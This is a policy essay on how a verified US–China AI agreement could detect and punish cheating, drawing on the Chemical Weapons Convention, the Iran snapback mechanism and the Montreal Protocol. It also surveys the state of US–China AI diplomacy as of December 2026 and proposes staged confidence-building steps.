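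If a single alarm could end an agreement between two honest states, the agreement would have only a 36% chance of lasting ten periods. Requiring two independent alarms would raise that to 95%. The verifier should therefore respond to a first alarm by asking the operator to explain it. An honest operator can usually do so, for example by producing the repair records of a faulty cooling system. A cheat has to confess, refuse to answer, or give an explanation that inspectors can test, so the answer can serve as the second check. Because the question also warns a cheat that someone has noticed, the verifier should already hold hashes of the operator's records, so that the operator can't rewrite them undetected.

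### From a question to a penalty

This procedure draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention and MIRI's draft AI treaty. The time limits for the first two steps come from MIRI's draft, and the others are illustrative.

| Step | Who decides | Time limit | If the accused is a great power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Any party, or the verifier's own staff | 36 hours to acknowledge, five days to answer | It can't stop the question, but it may not answer |
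| Managed access | Access goes ahead unless three quarters of a council object | 24 hours | It may turn inspectors away, which counts as a breach |
| Finding | A standing panel, by majority | 14 days after the inspection | It will probably reject the finding, but other states can act on it |
| Suspension of benefits | Each state that supplies a benefit | Seven days after the finding | It loses only what others supply |
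| Release of the others from their duties | Each of the other parties, for itself | 30 days later, if the breach continues | This may be the main penalty |

An inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can last up to 84 hours. If inspections here had the same limit, the procedure would take about a month from the first question to the suspension of benefits, which is half of a two-month breakout time.

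**Clarification.** Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state ten days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues halved this to five days for AI and suggest that even that may be too long. If the answer is unsatisfactory, Baker and colleagues recommend checking the suspicious site more intensively, for example by sampling more of its records, before asking to see anything more secret. These checks take up the operator's time and money, so they also give it a reason to keep good records.

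Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in a vote to stop an inspection. MIRI's draft agreement requires its governing council to approve inspections by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites. But the draft also lets a single state take "protective actions", which could include sabotage and military strikes, and the council reviews them only afterwards. Scher and colleagues intend force to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions. But a state that can't get an inspection has fewer peaceful ways to settle its doubts, so an agreement should make it easier to inspect a state than to punish it.

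The verifier's staff also need the power to begin the procedure, because governments might choose not to. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites researchers who documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, but no state requested a challenge inspection. To discourage frivolous requests, the treaty's council can consider making a state that abuses the procedure pay towards the inspection.

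If an agreement has only two parties, they can easily deadlock over whether one of them cheated. To avoid this, they could appoint a panel in advance, with two members from each side and three from other countries. The panel would decide only what happened, leaving governments to decide how to respond. A great power might ignore the panel, but a chip supplier in a third country would find it easier to act on the panel's finding than on one side's accusation.

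Baker and colleagues suggest that in extreme cases the verifier could demand that the accused switch off some or all of its computing clusters. This would stop a suspected violation at a declared site while inspectors investigate. But at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, idling a site with 100,000 chips for ten days would cost $48 million. After one alarm, there is a 73% chance that the operator is honest, so the members should compensate operators whom the investigation clears.

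**Repeated doubts.** A party might commit many small violations that no one can prove. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties to deter this. With monthly checks and the error rates above, an honest party has about a 2% chance of three or more alarms in a year, while a party that cheats in four months has a 96% chance. A small penalty after the third unexplained alarm would therefore rarely hurt an honest party, unless its alarms all came from the same fault.

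**Release from duties.** The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties already lets any party suspend its own duties under a treaty if another party's serious breach radically changes every party's position. An AI treaty should release parties from only some of their duties. If state A breaks a limit on training compute, state B may need to exceed the limit too, but it gains nothing if it stops reporting accidents.

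### Snapback: a penalty that no veto could block

Under the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions. Restoring sanctions normally takes a new resolution, which any of the Council's five permanent members can veto. Sievers and Daws (2020), in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*, describe how the Council's Resolution 2231 reversed this:

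1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is significant non-performance.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If the Council doesn't adopt that resolution, the old sanctions return when the 30 days end.

A veto therefore restores the sanctions instead of preventing them.

France, Germany and Britain opened the Iran nuclear deal's dispute process on January 14, 2020, according to a United Nations document (2025). The first stage was meant to last 15 days, but the participants extended it indefinitely. The three countries gave notice on August 28, 2025, more than five and a half years after opening the process and seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire. On September 19, a resolution to continue sanctions relief failed with four votes in favour and nine against, as UN Press' *Security Council Fails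 to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records. A Russian and Chinese attempt to gain more time failed by the same margin a week later, according to FDD's *UN Security Council Rejects Late Effort to Extend Iran Sanctions 'Snapback' Deadline* (2025), a brief by a Washington think tank. The sanctions returned on September 27, thirty days after the notice.

Snapback worked as a legal device, restoring an asset freeze, a ban on arms deals and penalties for developing ballistic missiles, although two permanent members of the UN Security Council objected. Takeyh, a Middle East scholar at the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that the demand for Iran to stop all enrichment was no longer only an American position.

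Snapback didn't bring Iran back into compliance. The Europeans had offered to postpone it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the Europeans thought Iran had not engaged seriously with the offer, while Iran's foreign minister said Iran had made good proposals of its own. A year later, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026), inspectors still couldn't verify what had happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. They had been unable to check the stockpile since Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, so snapback didn't cause that gap. The strikes also illustrate how "protective actions" can destroy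 equipment and leave everyone knowing less about what remains.

The sanctions also had no monitors. Russia and China argue that UN sanctions on Iran ended permanently in October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports that the sanctions committee had no chair and that the two countries had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts, which would report whether states were applying the sanctions. The Council has to agree on those experts by consensus, as Nichols (2026) explains in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, so the panel never began work. The reversed veto protected the sanctions but not the panel, and Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate on September 17, 2026.

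An AI agreement could copy snapback without its weaknesses. The monitors' mandate should continue unless members vote to end it. The penalty should also end once the verifier confirms that the breach is over. Lifting the restored UN sanctions on Iran takes a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto, so Iran can't be sure that complying would bring relief.

The text should specify who may trigger the penalty. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, but claimed in a letter published by the United Nations (2020) that it could still invoke snapback. The European participants disagreed. Requiring an independent finding first also helps. Britain argued in 2025 that a participant's notification was enough to start the process. Relying on notification alone made snapback quick, but easier for Russia and China to call illegitimate.

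The United States and China could resist a UN penalty much more easily than Iran, which is not a great power. Each will therefore have to penalize the other mainly by withdrawing benefits that it can end without a vote.

### What the other states can withhold

| Penalty | When it hurts the violator | Cost to the states that impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping sales of chips and chipmaking machines | Over months, because the violator keeps the chips it has | Lost sales, and a rival with more reason to build its own industry |
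| Ending access to rented chips abroad | Within hours or days | Lost rent, and disruption for customers who did nothing wrong |
| Closing markets to the violator's AI products | Over weeks or months | Loss of useful products, and probably retaliation |
| Resuming restricted development | Over months, as others catch up or pull ahead | A return to the danger that the agreement was meant to reduce |

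Stopping chip sales, the obvious penalty, works slowly. Suppose a country's computing capacity would otherwise double every six months, entirely through imports. Two months after sales stop, it still has 79% of the capacity it would have had, and after six months it has half. If the country rented 20% of its chips abroad, ending that access would immediately reduce its capacity by about as much as two months without sales.

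A penalty already in force can't deter a violation. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so threatening further restrictions would deter China less than it would deter a country that buys them freely. An agreement could give China monitored access to more chips, which it would lose if it cheated. Closing markets would have little effect on a publisher of open-weight models that earns nothing from users abroad.

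Resuming development is the only one of these penalties that might restore the balance after a successful breakout, but it also endangers whoever imposes it. It is better to suspend services first and resume development only in response to a breach that threatens to leave the others permanently behind.

The violator may also keep what it gained, because nobody can prove that it deleted every copy of a forbidden model. One remedy is to deduct compute from its future allowance. If inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a secret run, the deduction must be at least twice the compute the run used, so that cheating brings no gain on average. If the chance is 15%, the deduction must be almost seven times the compute used. This works only if the run didn't achieve a breakout.

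### Leaving the agreement

Great powers will want a right to leave. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice, while the Outer Space Treaty and the draft by Scher and colleagues require a year. The notice period gives the other parties time to respond, and it should be at least as long as they need to restart their own programmes.

But a state that is about to leave has little future cooperation to lose. With the earlier figures for a patient state (G = 8, C − P = 6 and d = 0.9), even certain detection wouldn't deter it from cheating in its last two periods. If a period is three months, that is half of a one-year notice period. Inspections should therefore become more frequent after a state gives notice, and penalties for cheating during the notice period should continue after it leaves.

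MIRI's draft goes much further, requiring a departing state to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines or make them permanently unusable. Other states could still take protective actions against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing barriers to exit is difficult. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and later sanctions didn't stop its weapons programme. A state that leaves because it believes its survival is at stake would be very unlikely to give up its chips, and a great power might refuse to sign an agreement it couldn't leave with its industry intact.

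Another option is to install switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters. This would make the threat of a shutdown immediate, but a false alarm or a stolen key could destroy billions of dollars' worth of equipment. A temporary shutdown that also needs a third country's approval would be safer.

### Starting again after a pause

If computing capacity doubles every six months, each side will have 16 times as much after a two-year pause. A training run that once took 100 days would take about six. If both sides then resumed without limits, they could make several large advances before testers had finished examining the first. It would be safer to limit the first runs to the size of those before the pause, and raise the limit only as models pass their tests.

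The parties also need to agree on what ends a pause. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a multi-year record of solving problems in keeping AI under human control, and expert consensus that the methods work. These aims are sensible, but two governments could argue for years about whether they have met them. Either the United States or China could also use its veto to prolong the pause, leaving the other no alternative but to withdraw.

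*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that development continue until agreed warning signs show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. Specified work would then slow or stop. The signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI systems do by themselves. Agreeing on them beforehand leaves less to argue about in a crisis. But the capability that triggered a pause doesn't disappear during it, so work can restart only after safeguards improve, for example once outside testers have tried and failed to defeat a monitoring system.

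Access should also be restored gradually after cheating. The violator could regain access to rented computing once inspectors have examined the site, and to new chips after, for example, a year of stricter monitoring. If it had no access to regain, it would have little reason to stop cheating.

### States that stay outside

Members of an agreement can limit trade with a state that never joins, even though it has no membership benefits to lose. From 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol banned imports of the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they banned exports to non-members. They also agreed to ban certain products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's rules. Developing countries that joined got extra time to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a common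 fund. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, though cheap substitutes for the chemicals also helped.

Trade limits put more pressure on outsiders as more countries join. Suppose an outsider gains 4 from ignoring the rules and would lose 10 if the whole world stopped trading with it. If its losses are proportional to the members' share of world trade, it does better by joining once they account for more than 40%. In AI, a small group could exert this much pressure from the start if it included Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, because their chips, chipmaking machines and memory are hard to replace.

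Restrictions on finished AI products would be harder to enforce. Members could stop a foreign company from selling access to its model, but couldn't stop people from copying an open-weight model. They also couldn't tell whether an outsider had used a forbidden model to design an imported medicine. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning products made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, and decided this wasn't feasible.

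The exception for non-members that follow the rules would suit Taiwan, whose signature China would oppose. It would also let a cautious government accept inspections before it was ready to ratify. For poorer countries, members could subsidise computing for permitted uses in monitored data centers, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund paid for safer chemicals. These offers would have little effect on an outsider that could make its own advanced chips, so they have the best chance of working before outsiders develop that ability.

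## Negotiating from where things stand in December 2026

The United States and China have no agreement that they could attach such penalties to. As of early December 2026, they have a dialogue, an incident channel that wasn't working in mid-November, and a spoken understanding about military AI. The other main commitments come from American companies, the European Union and a group of US partners.

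| Arrangement | Who accepted it | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | The two governments | Meetings, and a way to report AI incidents | Nobody |
| Shenzhen understanding, November | Trump and Xi, in conversation | Human involvement in military decisions | Nobody |
| White House Accord, September | Six American companies | Audits, internal controls and board review, all voluntary | An auditor that each company hires |
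| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU, by law | Tests, protection against theft, and incident reports for the largest models | The European Commission |
| San Francisco Declaration, November | The United States and nine partners | Cooperation on protecting AI supply chains | The ten governments themselves |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and also mentions a channel for incidents. China's statement confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That was an improvement on the Beijing summit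 in May. Two months later, Asia Society noted that China had announced a dialogue as a formal outcome of that summit but Washington had issued no matching statement.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notice would contain. In mid-November the channel still wasn't operating, and senior officials were contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times reported that he warned the two sides to "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

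Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but he described the agreement in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and later that no major operation should start without a human. If a general launched an attack and an AI system then picked the targets without asking anyone, that would break the broader rule but comply with the narrower one. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting includes the understanding, so there is no agreed text to show which version the two leaders meant. China's official news agency quoted Xi on keeping AI under human control in general, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military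 Situations* (2026).

The nearest precedent is from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers far more, but it will be hard to build on until it is put in writing.

### What companies and other governments have accepted

At a meeting on December 3, the signatories of the White House Accord accepted dates for several of their promises. By December 31, each company is to hire its external auditor, form an internal team on model safety, and announce how it will stop its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, it is to have minimum standards for these controls in place, according to CNA (2026). The dates help because in January anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are. But the standards are internal, so the companies could meet the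 deadline with six different sets.

American officials' early access to new models is voluntary too. Asia Society adds that the test for deciding which models the June executive order covers is classified. Chinese officials therefore can't tell which models their American counterparts have examined, or what a model would have to do to cause concern.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of anyone in the table. Under its AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP normally has to test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever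 is higher. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion. The law applies to American and Chinese developers that offer models in Europe. It excludes military systems and gives the Commission little power over a model that a company uses only for its own research.

In the San Francisco Declaration of November 15, the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates agreed on which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect, and resolved to set up working groups. The declaration contains no safety rule. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reprints the text, lists five proposed groups, including one on supply chains and one on security. VOA reports that the signatories also intend to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology.

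Such a coalition could be very useful to a verifier, because countries that track chips to stop smuggling also learn where the chips are. But the members designed it to protect their own supply chains, and if they use it only to keep chips from China, they give China another reason to build a chip industry they can't track. The Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines, was expected to sign a week after the first ten members, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Taiwan was not among those ten.

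### What Beijing says it wants

China set out its basic position in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative calls for AI to stay under human control and for testing based on how risky a system is. It supports discussions at the United Nations about an international AI body, and opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back.

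Chinese officials have kept to these themes. Xi said at the White House in September that the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's words. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, a foreign ministry spokeswoman objected to closed groups and to dividing countries by ideology. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, went further and accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain. China has meanwhile founded its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization,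 which began in July with 29 member countries, including Russia and Pakistan, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

None of these statements includes an offer to admit foreign inspectors or to limit how fast Chinese companies develop AI. But the Associated Press also quotes a social media account linked to Chinese state media, which said the United States must show that its safety rules work on its own companies before substantive talks can begin. This may be a bargaining position, but it is also a fair request, and the voluntary White House Accord can't satisfy it. If Congress passed a binding law, the United States would find out whether the Chinese government is willing to negotiate on those terms.

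The head of China's Ministry of State Security warned in September that people could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models to attack Chinese infrastructure. This concern gives Beijing an interest in hearing about incidents quickly, but it could equally lead Beijing to conclude that it needs models just as powerful.

### The case for a verified agreement

People who favour a verified agreement argue that a system that escapes control in one of the two countries could harm both, so each gains if the other is careful. Inspection would let each confirm that the other is being careful without having to trust it. Shih and colleagues argue that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate. They distinguish three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They write that the methods vary in maturity and that practical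 arrangements will need more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities and companies.

Amodei wants to go further. He told CBS that the long-term aim would be for the two countries to put a speed limit on AI progress, though he thought this would be very difficult.

On Fox News in September, David Sacks made the main objection to an agreement. He argued that the United States could check what the Soviet Union did during the Cold War, but that with AI "we don't have trust and we can't verify." On that view, an agreement would bind only the side that kept its word. But Sacks treats all limits alike, when inspectors could already confirm some of them at declared sites and have no good way to check others. His objection is strong against a limit on research done with permitted chips, but much weaker against a rule requiring notice of large training runs.

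Amodei's version has its own problem, because he also wants the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China to slow its progress. China's state-run Global Times called his proposals a "Cold War playbook". A government is less likely to open its data centers to a country that is trying to limit the chips in them. Amodei could answer that access to chips is one of the few things the United States has to offer, and that it would lose its bargaining power by granting access before an agreement.

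### The case for keeping the lead

Trump and Sacks think the United States would be foolish to slow down while it is ahead. Trump said after the September summit that the country led by at least a year and perhaps two, and "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Bessent argues that American developers also need their lead as a defence, because people are using Chinese models in cyberattacks. He doubts that the two countries would be holding talks at all if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

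The model of Armstrong and colleagues supports this position if the leader uses its lead to take precautions. But Trump has said that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes." A lead used only to go faster protects a country from its rival's ambitions but does not prevent accidents in its own laboratories.

If nobody can verify China's activity, as claimed, American officials can't be confident that they are a year ahead. Trump's estimates of the lead differ by a factor of two. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's general measure. That measure covers only published models, so it doesn't establish the size of the national lead either. The size matters because a country four months ahead has much less room for caution than one two years ahead.

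Chinese commentators also object that restrictions only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient, a view Asia Times (2026) describes as a consensus among them. Bessent's account partly supports this. He said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it may buy under licence, because it is building its own. He added that China was probably many years behind in chips, which is his side's best reply. If the most dangerous period comes within those years, the restrictions may still have been worth having, even if they eventually make China self-sufficient.

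### The case for deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different source of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI if it could stop the attempt, and that stopping it would be fairly easy. A state could start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centers as a last resort. Each side would know this and hold back from the most destabilising projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after nuclear strategy's mutual assured destruction, and think it largely exists already.

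Threatening sabotage is attractive because neither side has to trust the other or let anyone in, but a saboteur has to find the project first. The threat deters a secret project only if the chance of finding and stopping it in time is at least 57%, by the breakout condition worked out earlier with the same payoffs. Inspectors with access to declared sites could provide some of that chance, but a state without them has to rely entirely on its spies.

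Mistakes would also do far more harm. In the example with 1,000 data centers, only 27% of first alarms were real, which is tolerable when the response is a question. If the response were an attack, almost three in four attacks would hit a data center where no violation had occurred, and the state that was attacked might retaliate. A state that expected attacks would also have a reason to hide or scatter its chips, which would make the next alarm less reliable.

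Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate some of this and recommend that governments agree on a ladder of escalation, build large data centers far from cities and make what happens inside them more transparent. These measures are sensible, but deterrence that relies on them needs some of the same evidence as an agreement. Defenders of deterrence can still argue that rivals will be able to attack data centers whether or not anyone approves, so negotiators should assume the threat exists.

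### The case for rules on market access

A government with a large market can act without waiting for a treaty, as California did with car exhausts. The legal scholar Anu Bradford adds two conditions in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Regulators must be willing to set strict rules and able to enforce them, and the regulated business must be unable to escape the rules by moving. Rules on consumer goods meet the second condition because the consumers stay where they are.

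AI companies can offer different products in different markets more easily than carmakers. They run their best models on their own servers, so they can switch off a feature for European customers or offer them an older model. In 2024 Meta decided against an EU release of a new open-weight model that handled images, citing uncertainty about the rules. There is also a limit to the costs a market can impose. A developer that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would probably accept a rule that costs 5% of its total revenue, but would rather leave than accept one that costs 30%, such as a long halt.

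Several markets together could demand more. If jurisdictions that supply 60% of the developer's revenue adopted the same rule, even the 30% cost would be worth paying. The method would still miss free open-weight models and models that companies use only internally. It is best suited to tests, security and incident reports for commercial models, all of which the EU already requires.

### Five steps that could each fail

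Washington is already combining some of these choices. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Asia Society expected the talks to take one or two years and to produce several layers of small measures rather than a single arms-control treaty.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom point out that states keep easy promises, so compliance with small measures is weak evidence that they would keep hard ones. Each step should therefore include a test that someone could fail. A failed test would be evidence for Sacks's view that nobody can verify China's compliance, and a passed one would be evidence against it.

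| Step | What it requires | What success would prove | Sign that it has stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | An office on each side that answers at any hour, and a list of reportable incidents | Bad news can travel quickly between the two governments | Missed test calls, or incidents that one side first learns about from the press |
| Shared definitions | Engineers and lawyers who judge the same cases separately | Both sides would reach the same verdict on the same facts | Statements of principle, with no worked cases |
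| Joint tests of verification equipment | Chips, sensors and permission for each side to attack the other's devices | The equipment finds hidden work and seldom accuses honest operators | A refusal to let the other side attack a device, or to publish the score |
| A reciprocal trial at one site each | Managed access to a working data center for about three months | The methods work outside a laboratory and don't expose too much | An offer of a site that does no frontier work |
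| A binding rule | National laws, a verifier and agreed penalties | Rivals will accept a limit that costs them something | No draft law in one or both countries |

### Incident notice and shared definitions

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks an AI safety alert system between the US and China could work without strategic trust, since it only requires both countries to admit that they share vulnerabilities. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), he says it would need designated contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. The two countries have a poor record with direct lines. After American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

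Regular tests would show whether this line is better. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour. A year of weekly unannounced calls, all answered, would show with 95% confidence that the line fails less than about 6% of the time. But that would only prove that somebody answers. If one side reported an incident that the other could not have discovered for itself, that would be much stronger evidence.

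Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted in the same article, points out that the plan leaves out companies. The plan could fail as a result, because a government can't pass on what its companies haven't told it. Each country would need a law that requires developers to call the national office first.

To develop a shared definition of a reportable incident, teams from the two countries could each sort the same 100 real and invented incidents into those that require notice and those that don't. Suppose each team marks 20 as reportable, but only 15 are on both lists. The teams would agree on 90 of the 100 cases, but each side would still expect a warning about five incidents, a quarter of its list, that the other would not report. The teams should discuss the ten cases they disagree on and rewrite the definition until disagreements are rare. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and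 China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also recommends finding a way to define urgent safety concerns, along with sharing research.

Before serious talks on definitions, the United States and China should each name one body and give it written authority to speak for its government's other agencies. Asia Society notes that CAISI knows more than any other American agency about testing frontier models but can't stop a release. The White House removed CAISI's new director in April after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the agency to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. In China, several ministries share responsibility, and none is clearly in charge of judging the risks of frontier models.

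Weapons of mass destruction may be the easiest subject to start with. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024, and China's safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse. Both governments fear that terrorists and criminals could misuse AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. Cyberattacks are more urgent but harder to discuss, because each country suspects the other of carrying them out.

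### Testing the equipment together

An equipment test works best when both sides already know the right answer, as in the joint nuclear measurements of 1988. In each round, a sealed random draw would determine whether the operator runs only its declared job or hides another job inside it. The verifier would then say which had happened. If the equipment found all of 60 hidden jobs, the two sides could be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of jobs like those. To show that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 jobs with nothing hidden in them, it would have to pass about 3,000 such jobs without an alarm. Each side should also design some of the hidden jobs, because a device tested only against its makers' ideas will look better than it is.

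The H200 would be a convenient chip to start with because researchers have already used it in several verification experiments and China can buy it legally. But if Chinese companies are turning to domestic chips, verification equipment that works only on Nvidia chips would soon miss most of China's AI computing. Tests of the equipment should include Chinese chips from the beginning, and Beijing would have to supply them.

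Both governments would have to license the exchange of equipment, and they would need a venue. Singapore has the expertise, but Beijing may no longer consider it neutral because Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. Switzerland, which hosted the 2024 talks, did not sign. Neither side would have to expose a commercial model at this stage, because public models are enough to test the devices.

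### One data center each

After the laboratory stage, each country would offer one working data center. A site with 10,000 chips at the speeds assumed earlier could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, enough for a serious training run. The host would deposit a sealed list of 20 jobs that broke the trial's rules, then run them secretly. If the inspectors found all 20, both sides could be 95% confident that the detection rate was at least 86%. If they found 12, the governments would know that the methods weren't ready, without anyone having cheated on a real agreement.

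The trial also has to measure what the inspectors learn about the host's models and methods, because a host fears disclosure as much as a false accusation. Each government could rehearse at home, with its own engineers playing the foreign inspectors and then writing down everything they could work out. Britain and Norway did something similar from 2007, practising inspections of the dismantling of a mock nuclear weapon. If the rehearsal reveals too much, the host can shield more before foreign inspectors arrive.

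Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the whole site for the 90 days would cost about $43 million. If the inspections slowed its work by 5%, compensation would come to a little over $2 million. A government that still refused would probably be worried about secrets, or about what the inspectors would find. Even successful inspections would prove nothing about undeclared sites, so the parties would have to estimate that risk from chip sales and intelligence.

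### A rule with legal force

The first binding rule could require each side to declare large training runs in advance and let inspectors monitor them. It could also require each resulting model to pass an agreed test before anyone used it, including the company that made it. This would slow development somewhat, so complying would be stronger evidence of commitment than taking part in an incident line.

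The sequence is also most likely to stop here. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, though he also called for care. A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the US Senate. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it more easily. Either way, Congress would have to make the companies' voluntary promises legally binding, and China would need rules for models that its companies use only internally. The first visible sign of progress would be a draft law in each country, which officials could begin writing before the site trials finish.

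If the steps begin in January 2027 and follow one after another, each taking six months, the rule would arrive in mid-2029, after the next American president has taken office. The incident line, the definitions and the equipment tests don't depend on one another, so the two governments could work on all three at the same time and have the rule in place by mid-2028. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish the names of the two offices that will answer the incident line and the date of the first test call.
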